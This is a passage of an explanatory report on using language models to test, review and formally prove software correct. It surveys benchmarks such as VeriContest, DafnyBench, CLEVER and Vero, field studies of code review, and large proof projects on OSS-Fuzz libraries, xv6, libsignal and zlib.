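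A language model can often work out what the specific rules are. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic presented an agent that reads a function's name, comments, type annotations and documentation, infers properties the function should have, and writes tests for them with a Python tool called Hypothesis. From the name `largest`, it might infer that the result must be in the list. Hypothesis would very probably try a short list such as `[-1]`, and the test would fail. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in Python libraries. The researchers carefully reviewed each one before reporting it, because a test can fail on correct code if the inferred property is wrong.

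Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Fleischer, Matrosov and two colleagues, December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The simplest methods worked best, which is encouraging for small teams that can't build anything elaborate. Luu similarly found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a plain request did better than most requests for a particular technique.

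Researchers tried the methods on historical bugs and also used them to search for new ones, and each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the other. The number of historical bugs is known, so researchers can calculate the share a method catches. But the model's training data may have included those bugs, and they are all bugs that somebody managed to find. A newly discovered bug can't have been in the training data, but nobody knows how many others the method missed.

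Researchers can also plant bugs and count how many the tests catch, as Anthropic did to compare tests with proof in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The researchers know exactly how many bugs they planted, but those bugs may be easier or harder to catch than the ones programmers and models produce.

### Why AI-written code is hard to review

Human reviewers can notice that a program does something silly without a formal oracle, but only if they understand the program. The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that working with AI removes a safeguard programmers seldom thought about. Programmers who change an unfamiliar program by hand have to understand it, or the change won't work. When an AI makes the change and it passes the automatic tests, a reviewer can approve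 it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal that the reviewer didn't understand.

Reviewers have to judge their own understanding, which people do badly. Spinellis cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill tend to overrate themselves because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. He concludes that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI code. He also cites experiments in which students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. Reviewers most need to understand how code works, and people overestimate their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of facts or procedures.

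The faults are also harder to see. A human programmer's mistake often comes from a lapse of attention or a wrong assumption, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently has a good chance of noticing it. A language model writes probable code, so its mistakes, such as `best = 0`, tend to look like code that works. People also tend to trust automated recommendations too much, so they accept more wrong ones and are less likely to notice omissions, such as a missing test.

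This explanation is plausible and agrees with what experienced programmers report, but most of the psychology comes from studies of other tasks. Spinellis doesn't measure whether reviewers miss more faults in AI-written code than in human-written code. If he is right about the missing safeguard, a team could restore some of it by asking reviewers to predict what a change will do on a few awkward inputs before running it. A reviewer who worked out by hand what `largest` returns for `[-3, -1, -2]` would find the bug.

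Adding more checks helps less than it seems to when they all share the same limitation. Anthropic's engineers describe a bug in Claude Code that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during a session. The model kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made earlier choices, so users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Some also reached their usage limits faster than expected, probably because of the same bug.

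The change that caused this had passed several human reviews, several automated reviews and the unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The bug came from how three parts of the system interacted, which human and automated reviewers can easily miss when they look at one part at a time. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the engineers' own sessions.

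### What the field studies measure

To see how well review is holding up in general, researchers follow many developers at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the company later undid didn't rise.

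Developers probably didn't meet the target by submitting code that obviously didn't work, since the revert rate didn't rise. But with twice as many changes, the same rate means twice as many reverts, so the company's users may have encountered more faults in total.

A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of correcting it with another one. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and the company notices and reverts half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes then doubles to 8%, but overstretched reviewers and users catch only a quarter of them in time, the revert rate is still 2%. Meanwhile, the share of changes that are faulty and stay in the code has risen from 2% to 6%, and there are twice as many changes.

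The revert rate cannot distinguish that company from one whose quality held steady. The target of doubling pull requests could also lower the revert rate, because developers can meet it by splitting the same work into smaller changes, which are less likely to need reverting than large ones.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures applied to the same project, each release would contain a little over twice as much coding activity as before.

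Slow checking could explain that difference if much of the additional code is stuck in a review backlog. But developers may also be breaking their work into more steps, trying and abandoning more ideas, or putting more into each release. Even with instant checking, a company would still have to decide what to build and when to release a new version. The study is strong evidence that more code doesn't mean proportionately more software, but weak evidence about how many faults the software contains.

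A more direct approach would trace each known fault back to the change that introduced it, record whether a person or an AI wrote that change, and measure how long the fault survived. This avoids the main problem with revert rates because it also counts faults that developers fixed without reverting the change. It still misses faults that nobody has found, which makes recent code, including most AI-written code, look cleaner than it is because people have had less time to find its faults. A fair comparison would need human and AI changes of the same age, from the same projects, and of similar difficulty, because developers don't hand tasks to an AI at random.

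### Can AI reviewers relieve the bottleneck?

If people can't review everything, they can have AI do it. Whether this saves time depends on how often the AI misses faulty changes and how often it flags sound ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 18 faulty changes and 98 sound ones. A person who examines only those 116 has about an eighth of the original work, and two faulty changes get through. But about five in six flags are false alarms, and people who keep seeing false alarms stop taking them seriously. If the AI catches only 30% of the faulty changes, 14 of the 20 get through.

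*Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) reports a result closer to the second case. Walker tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known security flaws. With good prompts and tools, it found up to 28.5% of the flaws, but it also raised many false alarms. Walker's company, ZeroPath, sells a more elaborate system for finding such flaws, so it benefits if a model does badly without one. The model is also several generations old. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now, but it shows that a reviewer can be useful for finding bugs and still be useless for deciding that code is safe to approve.

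False alarms seem to be falling. The database company Materialize says in *Finding Bugs using LLMs* that Claude Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than its predecessor but raised fewer false alarms. It looked at more of the surrounding code to confirm that a bug could really occur, which also made it more expensive to run. This is only one firm's experience, and it calls its evaluations limited. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models which detect nearly every real bug also tend to flag code that someone has already fixed. Anthropic hasn't published the false-alarm rate of its Mythos model, so its list of discoveries doesn't show how much work people had to do to separate real bugs from false alarms.

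None of these results show whether an AI reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes as an AI author. Walker used flaws from real software, most of them presumably made by people, and a model might find people's mistakes easily but miss its own. Better evidence comes from models that test their own code. In Luu's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly a quarter of the programs had faults that the agents' own tests generally didn't reveal. In Shashank's tasks with planted conflicts, the models' tests repeated the misunderstandings in their code, though ordinary requests are less likely to cause such misunderstandings.

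A separate reviewer may do better. The two Claude reviewers in the Bun project caught serious mistakes, but some regressions got past both them and the tests. Nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate from this without knowing how many faults the reviewers caught.

Researchers could measure how much AI reviewers' blind spots overlap by having several models review the same faulty programs. The programs would have to include some written by each model, to show whether a model is worse at finding its own mistakes than another model's. Until someone publishes such figures for current models, a team that relies on two AI reviewers is guessing how many additional mistakes the second one catches.

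Tests or a different kind of tool are a safer second check than another copy of the same model, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. A team can also require an AI reviewer to supply an input that triggers each bug it reports, so that a false alarm takes seconds to rule out instead of an hour, but this doesn't help find bugs in code the reviewer approves.

Even if a reviewer found all the bugs, people would still have to fix them. In mid-May 2026, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met to discuss weaknesses that a new Anthropic model had found in the company's code. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft was struggling to fix them fast enough. Each fix also changes the code, so somebody has to test and review it before it reaches users.

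## How well can models prove their own code correct?

A machine-checked proof can rule out faults that tests and reviewers miss, but in 2025 models could rarely write one. On *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 small tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3 got 72.6% of the programs right but only 4.9% of the proofs. By late 2026 models could prove nearly everything on some benchmarks and much less on others. Scores depend heavily on what the model has to write, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success.

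### Two kinds of proof tool

In Dafny and Verus, the author writes the program and its specification, then adds hints, mainly loop invariants and assertions (facts that should hold at a particular line). The tool turns all this into logical statements, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one.

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The specification requires the result to be *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The solver needs a hint, which is that after *i* rounds the running total is *i*(*i* + 1)/2. This holds at the start, when both are zero. The next round adds *i* + 1, and

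*i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2

which is the same formula one round later. After *n* rounds, it gives the specification. The solver does the algebra, so the model only has to think of the invariant. If a hint is missing or wrong, Dafny reports which statement it couldn't prove, sometimes with an input that breaks it.

In Lean and Rocq, the proof writer builds the proof step by step, using commands called tactics, and the kernel checks the result. Some tactics automate routine reasoning, but the proof writer usually has to write much more. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about a function that reverses the digits of an integer. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean for it in two minutes. The central idea was a loop invariant, essentially the same one used in an existing Verus proof that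 the model hadn't been given.

Finding the invariant is often the hard part with either kind of tool. Lean produces a complete proof that anyone can check again, but Verus reports only its solver's result, which nobody can check without Verus.

### The same problems, five tasks

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps of writing verified code separately. It has 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a specification, a Rust program and a Verus proof. Ten models had one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the best end-to-end score.

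| What the model receives | What it has to write | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language description | Program | 97.5% |
| Specification | Program | 77.4% |
| Plain-language description | Specification | 57.2% |
| Specification and program | Proof hints | 13.8% |
| Plain-language description | Specification, program and proof | 6.8% |

A program counted as correct if it passed every test within the time limit. A specification had to accept right outputs, reject wrong ones and have the same precondition as the reference. A proof counted if Verus accepted the model's hints, and the model couldn't change the program or the specification.

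Adding hints to finished code is the easier of the two tasks that end in a proof, because someone has already chosen the algorithm and defined what "correct" means. It is still difficult here, since the median reference proof has 12 loop invariants. When it starts from plain language, a model must get the program, specification and proof right. Multiplying the separate success rates for these three parts gives 7.7%, close to the 6.8% that GPT-5.5 achieved.

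Formal specifications are also unfamiliar to models. Adding one to the plain-language description reduced GPT-5.5's success at writing the program from 97.5% to 84.5%. Xie and colleagues found that models often copied number types from the specification into the program, where they cause errors because they exist only in Verus specifications.

### Filling in hints for Dafny

DafnyBench (2024) tests only hint-filling. It consists of 782 verified Dafny programs with their invariants and assertions removed, and a model has to restore enough of these hints for Dafny to accept each program. The best score in the original study was 68%.

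In June 2026 Breen and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.7% of the programs (725) when given up to 20 attempts at each. After each failure, the model was given Dafny's error report, its last attempt and running notes on earlier ones. The same model solved 68.5% in a single attempt. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 54.6% to 88.9%, and most of the improvement came within five attempts. A solution didn't count if it changed the specification or told Dafny to assume something without proof.

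The team also built a harder benchmark of 250 contest problems. For each one, the model received a description and a specification and had to write both the program and the proof. AxDafny solved 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in one attempt. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems but only 28% of the hard ones.

Many of these proved programs were too slow to use. Breen and colleagues translated the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contest's tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The translation caused some of the slowness, but the specifications also didn't require speed, so a model could use whichever algorithm was easiest to prove correct.

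### VeriContest five months later

VeriContest's low proof scores were out of date within months. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark, which by their count had 1,007 problems. They work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers. The agents were allowed 40 official checks per theorem but never needed more than seven, and 71% of the proofs passed on the first check. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

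This test differed slightly from the original because Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, and a mistake in translation could have made a theorem easier to prove. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched. They used test suites to confirm 658 of the translated specifications. For most of the rest, an agent compared the translation with the original, but for 178 they reviewed only a sample of 40 and found no errors.

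They also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 (36%) on the first attempt and 49 (98%) within ten. GPT-5.5 had solved 48.5% of a more typical set of 200 problems after ten rounds of repair. The newer model therefore did much better, even though its problems were probably harder.

Memorisation could explain some of that improvement, because the Verus proofs have been public since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 came out. It is a much weaker explanation for the Lean results, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. The model could at most have remembered an invariant, and would still have had to build the proof around it.

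The result held for more than one model. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proved all ten at every effort setting, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

Opus 5.5's perfect score covers only problems with a proof that somebody had already found fairly quickly. When Xie and colleagues built VeriContest, they discarded 354 of the 1,360 problems they attempted because neither their coding agent nor their experts could verify them in the time allowed. Opus 5.5 also received the specification and the program, so it only had to write the proof. GPT-5.5 got only 57.2% of the specifications right, so its end-to-end score couldn't have been higher than that even with perfect proofs. The 6.8% end-to-end rate comes from models of spring 2026 and is a poor guide to what newer ones would achieve.

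### The effect of a larger budget

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, shows how much a score can change even when the model stays the same. Yao used 423 Lean specifications from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). For each, the model had to write both the program and the proof. A solution counted if Lean accepted it without placeholders, added axioms or similar shortcuts.

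| GPT-5.4's setup | Solved |
|---|---|
| Five attempts, without reasoning first | 24.6% |
| Agent with 10 calls to the model | 60.3% |
| Agent with 50 calls to the model | 95.0% |

The agent could reason before answering, see the whole conversation and search Lean's mathematics library for useful theorems. In its first ten calls, it submitted code to Lean about 3.5 times on average, fewer than the five attempts in the original setup. The first jump therefore came from better preparation rather than more attempts, and the second came from the extra calls.

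Yao also tried tree search, in which one agent directs several others to explore different approaches. His first version solved 67.8% within 50 calls, well below the plain agent. A later version solved more of the moderately difficult tasks with fewer tokens, but the plain agent was still better on the hardest ones.

The 423 specifications include the 189 tasks from VERINA, of which GPT-5.4 solved 96.3%. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had proved only 29 of those tasks and GPT-5.1 only 35. The two experiments used different models and methods, and Yao's agent could rewrite a program to make it easier to prove. Still, it now looks likely that many of the programs Amrollahi and colleagues had to leave undecided were correct and provable.

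### CLEVER and the definition of success

CLEVER contains 161 short problems that each start from a plain-language description. The model writes a specification in Lean and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed one problem.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with three agents. The most successful was Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which had one attempt of up to an hour at each task in a run. Its results depend on the definition of success:

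| What counts as success | Claude Code's result |
|---|---|
| The specification is a valid reading of the description | 159 of 161 |
| The specification is provably equivalent to the reference | 67 of 161 |
| The program provably meets Claude's own valid specification | 151 of 157 |
| CLEVER's full rule | 59 of 161 |

These figures combine two or three runs with different prompts. The third row excludes four problems that are impossible because of defects in the benchmark. Its end-to-end rate is 96.2% for two runs combined and 92.4% for the better run alone.

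The main reason for the difference is that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. One, for a cipher, shifts the letters the wrong way, so a program that meets it decrypts the text instead of encrypting it. Another, about remainders after division, should have required a certain result if the divisor is positive. Instead it required both the result and a positive divisor, which no program can satisfy when the divisor is zero. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

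In 13 other problems, the description was ambiguous and the model chose a different reading from the reference. For example, one reference allows the output in any order, while the model's specification requires the original order. Asking Claude for several readings of each problem hardly helped.

The 96.2% is less certain than the 59. Lean checked the proofs, but the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. CLEVER was also public before these models came out, so they may have memorised parts of it. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the main finding, however, because a model that had memorised the references would have reproduced their errors instead of reporting them.

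### Starting from a Python program

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can translate a Python program into Lean, decide which theorems about the translation are worth proving, and prove them. Scores are low: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22. Both agents could use Lean's feedback as they worked. The benchmark has 884 tasks, but these scores come from 176 test items in its core and don't include its 282 industry tasks.

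The agent's score of 0.29 is a geometric mean of three measures: whether the Lean file passes the type checker, whether its proofs are complete, and how well its theorems match those a human curator chose. It doesn't mean that the agent solved 29% of the tasks. One weak measure lowers the whole score. If the first two were perfect and the third were 0.1, the score would be the cube root of 0.1, or about 0.46.

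Every file from both agents passed the type checker, but their theorems matched the curator's at a rate of at most 0.105. Miranda and colleagues conclude that choosing the right theorem is at least as big an obstacle as proving it. That is plausible, but another language model judged the matches. Also, as with CLEVER, a mismatch with a single reference doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake, because an agent can prove useful properties that the curator didn't choose.

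### Whole repositories

Most real programs have many parts, and a proof about one often depends on facts about others. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) preserves these connections by taking 500 proof tasks from 23 Lean repositories along with the surrounding files. The model still has to write only the proofs.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) also had models write the code. Their benchmark has 43 Lean projects based on real repositories, with 2,705 specifications in total. Each agent had 90 minutes per project, and a project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting had the best score, solving 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight.

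In the same run, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. That is much higher than the share of projects it completed, but only a complete set of proofs shows that a whole project meets its specifications. The failures also cluster in some projects. A project has about 63 specifications on average. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete a project of that size only about once in 5,000 tries, far less often than GPT-5.5 did.

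According to Ye and colleagues, the unproved specifications in a project often depend on the same few missing invariants. Successful agents built a shared collection of intermediate theorems and used them in several proofs. Agents in the other runs, writing their own code, proved 83.9% of the specifications that one set of solutions had proved without intermediate theorems, and 50.6% of those it had proved using a chain of four or more.

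Writing the code itself can make an agent's proofs easier or harder. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications, up from 201 with the original algorithm. But on 17 occasions, an agent completed a project when given the code and failed when it had to write the code itself.

The 90-minute limit may also have lowered some agents' scores, since Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still adding to their proofs when it ended. These models came before Opus 5.5, which solved VeriContest's proof task, so the scores may already understate what the best agents can do with a repository.

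### When no proof turns up

A failed search doesn't show whether the program is wrong, the specification is impossible to meet, or the model just didn't find a proof.

Sometimes the model just needed more time. On 62 of Yao's tasks, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved only 20 after 20 calls, but it solved another 22 in the next ten. A researcher who stopped at 20 calls might have concluded that the model couldn't solve most of these tasks. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 ten theorems that had been expensive to prove. It gave up on each within about two minutes at its lowest effort setting, but proved all ten at its two highest.

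In other cases, more time is very unlikely to help. One CLEVER task essentially requires a proof of the Collatz conjecture, and another depends on an open question about prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence.

An agent that cannot prove code correct can sometimes prove that the code or its specification is faulty. The Vero benchmark accepts a formal proof that the supplied code violates its specification, that no program could meet a particular specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. Ye and colleagues used such proofs while building the benchmark to find errors that human reviewers had missed.

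## Can proof scale to the software people use, and at what cost?

Benchmarks consist mostly of small programs that come with a specification. The software people use is much larger and changes all the time, and most of its developers never thought of proving it correct. For years, the best evidence on what such a proof would cost came from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and which programs can communicate. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code behaves as its formal specification requires.

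*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures for seL4: 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines, about as many as the Bun translation added, would need 23 million lines of proof and 2,300 person-years. This may be an underestimate, because the seL4 team kept the kernel small and designed it with the proof in mind.

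The ratio was lower for CompCert, a C compiler written and proved correct in Rocq. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Few organisations could afford to write that much proof.

astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two obstacles besides cost. Older programming languages may lack the necessary tools, starting with a mathematically precise definition of what each statement does. COBOL, which many organisations still use, is an example. People also may not switch to a verified program once somebody has written it.

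In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would change the economics of verification by writing the proofs. He also said that AI increases the need for proof, since he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Within a year, several groups had tried using AI to write proofs for real software.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest attempt came in October 2026, when Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a company that sells formal verification, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz-testing open-source software.

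A proof needs a specification, and writing one for each of 123 libraries would have taken people a long time. But every library in OSS-Fuzz already has at least one harness, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library, perhaps as a file to read. Anthropic and Theorem converted these harnesses automatically into formal specifications. The two kinds of result look like this:

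- Fuzz test: the program didn't crash on any input the fuzzer tried.
- Theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible fraction of them. A proof covers them all, for example by using the loop invariant that the current position in a file is never past its end.

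Suppose a harness turns its bytes into a list of numbers and passes the list to a C version of `largest`. The repaired function starts from the first number, so it reads memory outside the list when the list is empty. The theorem is therefore false, and Claude could not prove it until someone handled the empty list. The theorem is true of the faulty original, because that version starts from zero and never reads outside the list.

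The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions a processor carries out, not the C that programmers wrote. The compiler therefore doesn't have to be trusted, because a compiler bug that made a safe program unsafe would make the proof fail. Working on compiled code also avoids both obstacles that astrangeattractor lists. A precise description of one processor works for programs in any language that compiles to it, and nobody has to switch to a rewritten library.

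The drawback is that the proofs get longer. A single line of C can become several machine instructions, and a proof has to track which value is in each of the processor's storage slots and what every memory address refers to. Anthropic and Theorem made this easier by compiling the libraries for RISC-V, an open processor design with a much simpler instruction set than x86, the design used in most desktop computers and servers.

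EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 harnesses, or entry points, across the 123 libraries. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A compiled program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the total for all the proofs at a billion lines, possibly because of a different counting method.

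### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

While building the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. OpenNET cites a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of it.

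A fuzzer finds a bug only if it happens to generate an input that triggers it. A prover has to justify every instruction, so the proof fails at any instruction that could go wrong, even on a rare input.

To compare the two methods directly, Anthropic and Theorem reportedly planted seven bugs, of which random tests missed five and the proof missed none. The proof's result mainly shows that the theorem covers the kind of bugs they planted, since a sound checker can't accept a proof of a false theorem. The random tests' result is more informative, though seven bugs are too few to reliably estimate how often such tests miss bugs, and a longer run might have caught more.

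Two further experiments covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard version of Python.

CPython is a large C program with no official mathematical description, so the proof depends on a formal account of its behavior that somebody wrote. To check that account against CPython, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time. They differed for about 850 programs, and OpenNET reports that these differences were known edge cases.

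### What the 239 theorems leave out

The theorems cover only the code that the harnesses reach, so a function that no harness calls could be full of bugs without affecting the result. The 123 libraries are also a minority of the more than 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests, and the success rate on the others could be lower.

The programs in the proofs also differ from the ones people run. Each ran on a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and was statically linked, so one file contained the library and all the other code the program needed. Most programs instead use dynamic linking, loading shared libraries when they start. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) cites Anthropic and Theorem's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically.

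A user of libexpat on an ordinary laptop therefore runs different instructions from the ones Claude verified. The proof is no longer a guarantee for the user's version, but it is still good evidence, because the same C code produced both versions and any bug Claude found in that code is probably in both.

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Real hardware can behave in ways the model doesn't include, and the model can be wrong. A separate project on an operating-system kernel found a modeling mistake.

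### A whole kernel in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Zeldovich also worked on the Anthropic study. At 6,657 lines of C and assembly, xv6 is similar in size to seL4, but it was not designed for verification. It is also harder to reason about in some ways. The original seL4 proof assumed a single processor core and trusted the compiler, while the xv6 proof covers eight cores that share memory and applies to the compiled kernel.

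The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages in response. The proof has to cover the kernel, the shell that reads commands, and the `echo` program. It has to hold however the eight cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails during a file write.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code agents to write the proofs and some of the intermediate specifications. But the two researchers designed the overall approach in detail, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper in total. The project took 102 days, including building the framework. If both worked on it full time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

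The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the xv6 project could use a proof framework and a model of RISC-V that other researchers had built since 2009. The xv6 theorem also restricts what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it. And the person-years exclude the cost of running the agents. But even if the true saving in labour is several times smaller, verifying a kernel of this size now takes much less work than it did.

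The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. It also uncovered a bug in the official RISC-V model, which the proof assumes is correct. Many projects can use the same model, so one undetected mistake in it could undermine all their proofs, though each project is also another chance to find it.

### Moving to x86, Lean and C++

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 have started working on the processors that Anthropic and Theorem left out. Their project began in mid-September 2026, and by October 30 they had published a Lean proof about a complete x86 program. Leip believes the proof is the first to cover a Linux program of this kind from start to finish.

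The program uses glibc, the C library in most Linux systems. Before the programmer's own code begins, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the simpler library in the RISC-V study. It also chooses among several versions of common routines to suit the processor. On Zellic's machine, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and a proof may have to consider two possibilities at each jump. The musl routine has 14 instructions, including four jumps.

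Zellic's theorem has many conditions, including that the program is single-threaded and statically linked, that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the programmer's code runs. The work so far took only about six weeks, but a proof for one processor model is far from covering the x86 computers people own.

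ARM, the processor design in nearly all phones, is further along. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents worked on the proofs on their own. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

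The properties go well beyond the absence of crashes. One, forward secrecy, means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for two-person conversations, not all of libsignal. They also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but three times the length of seL4's code.

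Another approach is to rewrite a program in a language made for proofs. In the lean-zip project, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib from C to Lean. De Moura reports that the result passed the test suite, and that the AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and any file under one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes).

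Lean source code is much easier to reason about than processor instructions, but it needs other software to run. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed lean-zip, a verified implementation of zlib, and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof was valid but did not cover the runtime, as a proof about the compiled program would have had to. The many programs that use the C version of zlib also gain nothing from lean-zip until their developers switch to it, a problem the binary approach avoids.

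Category Labs used proof on existing C++ while developing software for Monad, a blockchain. Monad's reserve balance is a part of the design meant to ensure that accounts can pay their transaction fees. The team modelled the written design in Rocq and tried to prove that the fees would always be covered. Within a few weeks it found a mistake, before anyone had written the code. It later proved that the C++ function for these checks is equivalent to the Rocq model.

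According to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), Category Labs found that leading models often missed bugs when asked to review the code, but caught them when asked to construct a proof about it. This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is plausible because a reviewer can skip over a step that looks right, while a proof assistant won't accept a proof until the author has justified that step.

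If so, an attempted proof can be worth paying for even if nobody finishes it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a toolkit for building agents into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call the result good news but point out that such a run doesn't show the remaining code is correct.

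### Why lines of proof are a poor measure

Judged by length alone, proof seems to take more work now than it did for seL4. The figures in the last row of this table come from reports of the Anthropic study and cover one entry point in cJSON, a small library that reads JSON.

| Verified code | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
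| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | Full specification, C source |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | Screen output and kernel safety, compiled code |
| cJSON entry point | 391 | 630,000 | 1,600 | No crashes on inputs under 64 MB, compiled code |

cJSON's ratio of proof to code is about 70 times seL4's, even though the property proved is much weaker. But only about a tenth of the 630,000 lines of proof reportedly concerned cJSON. The rest presumably dealt with other code in the same file, such as the C library, which the 391 lines of code don't include. Counting only that tenth gives about 160 lines of proof per line of code, or seven times seL4's ratio.

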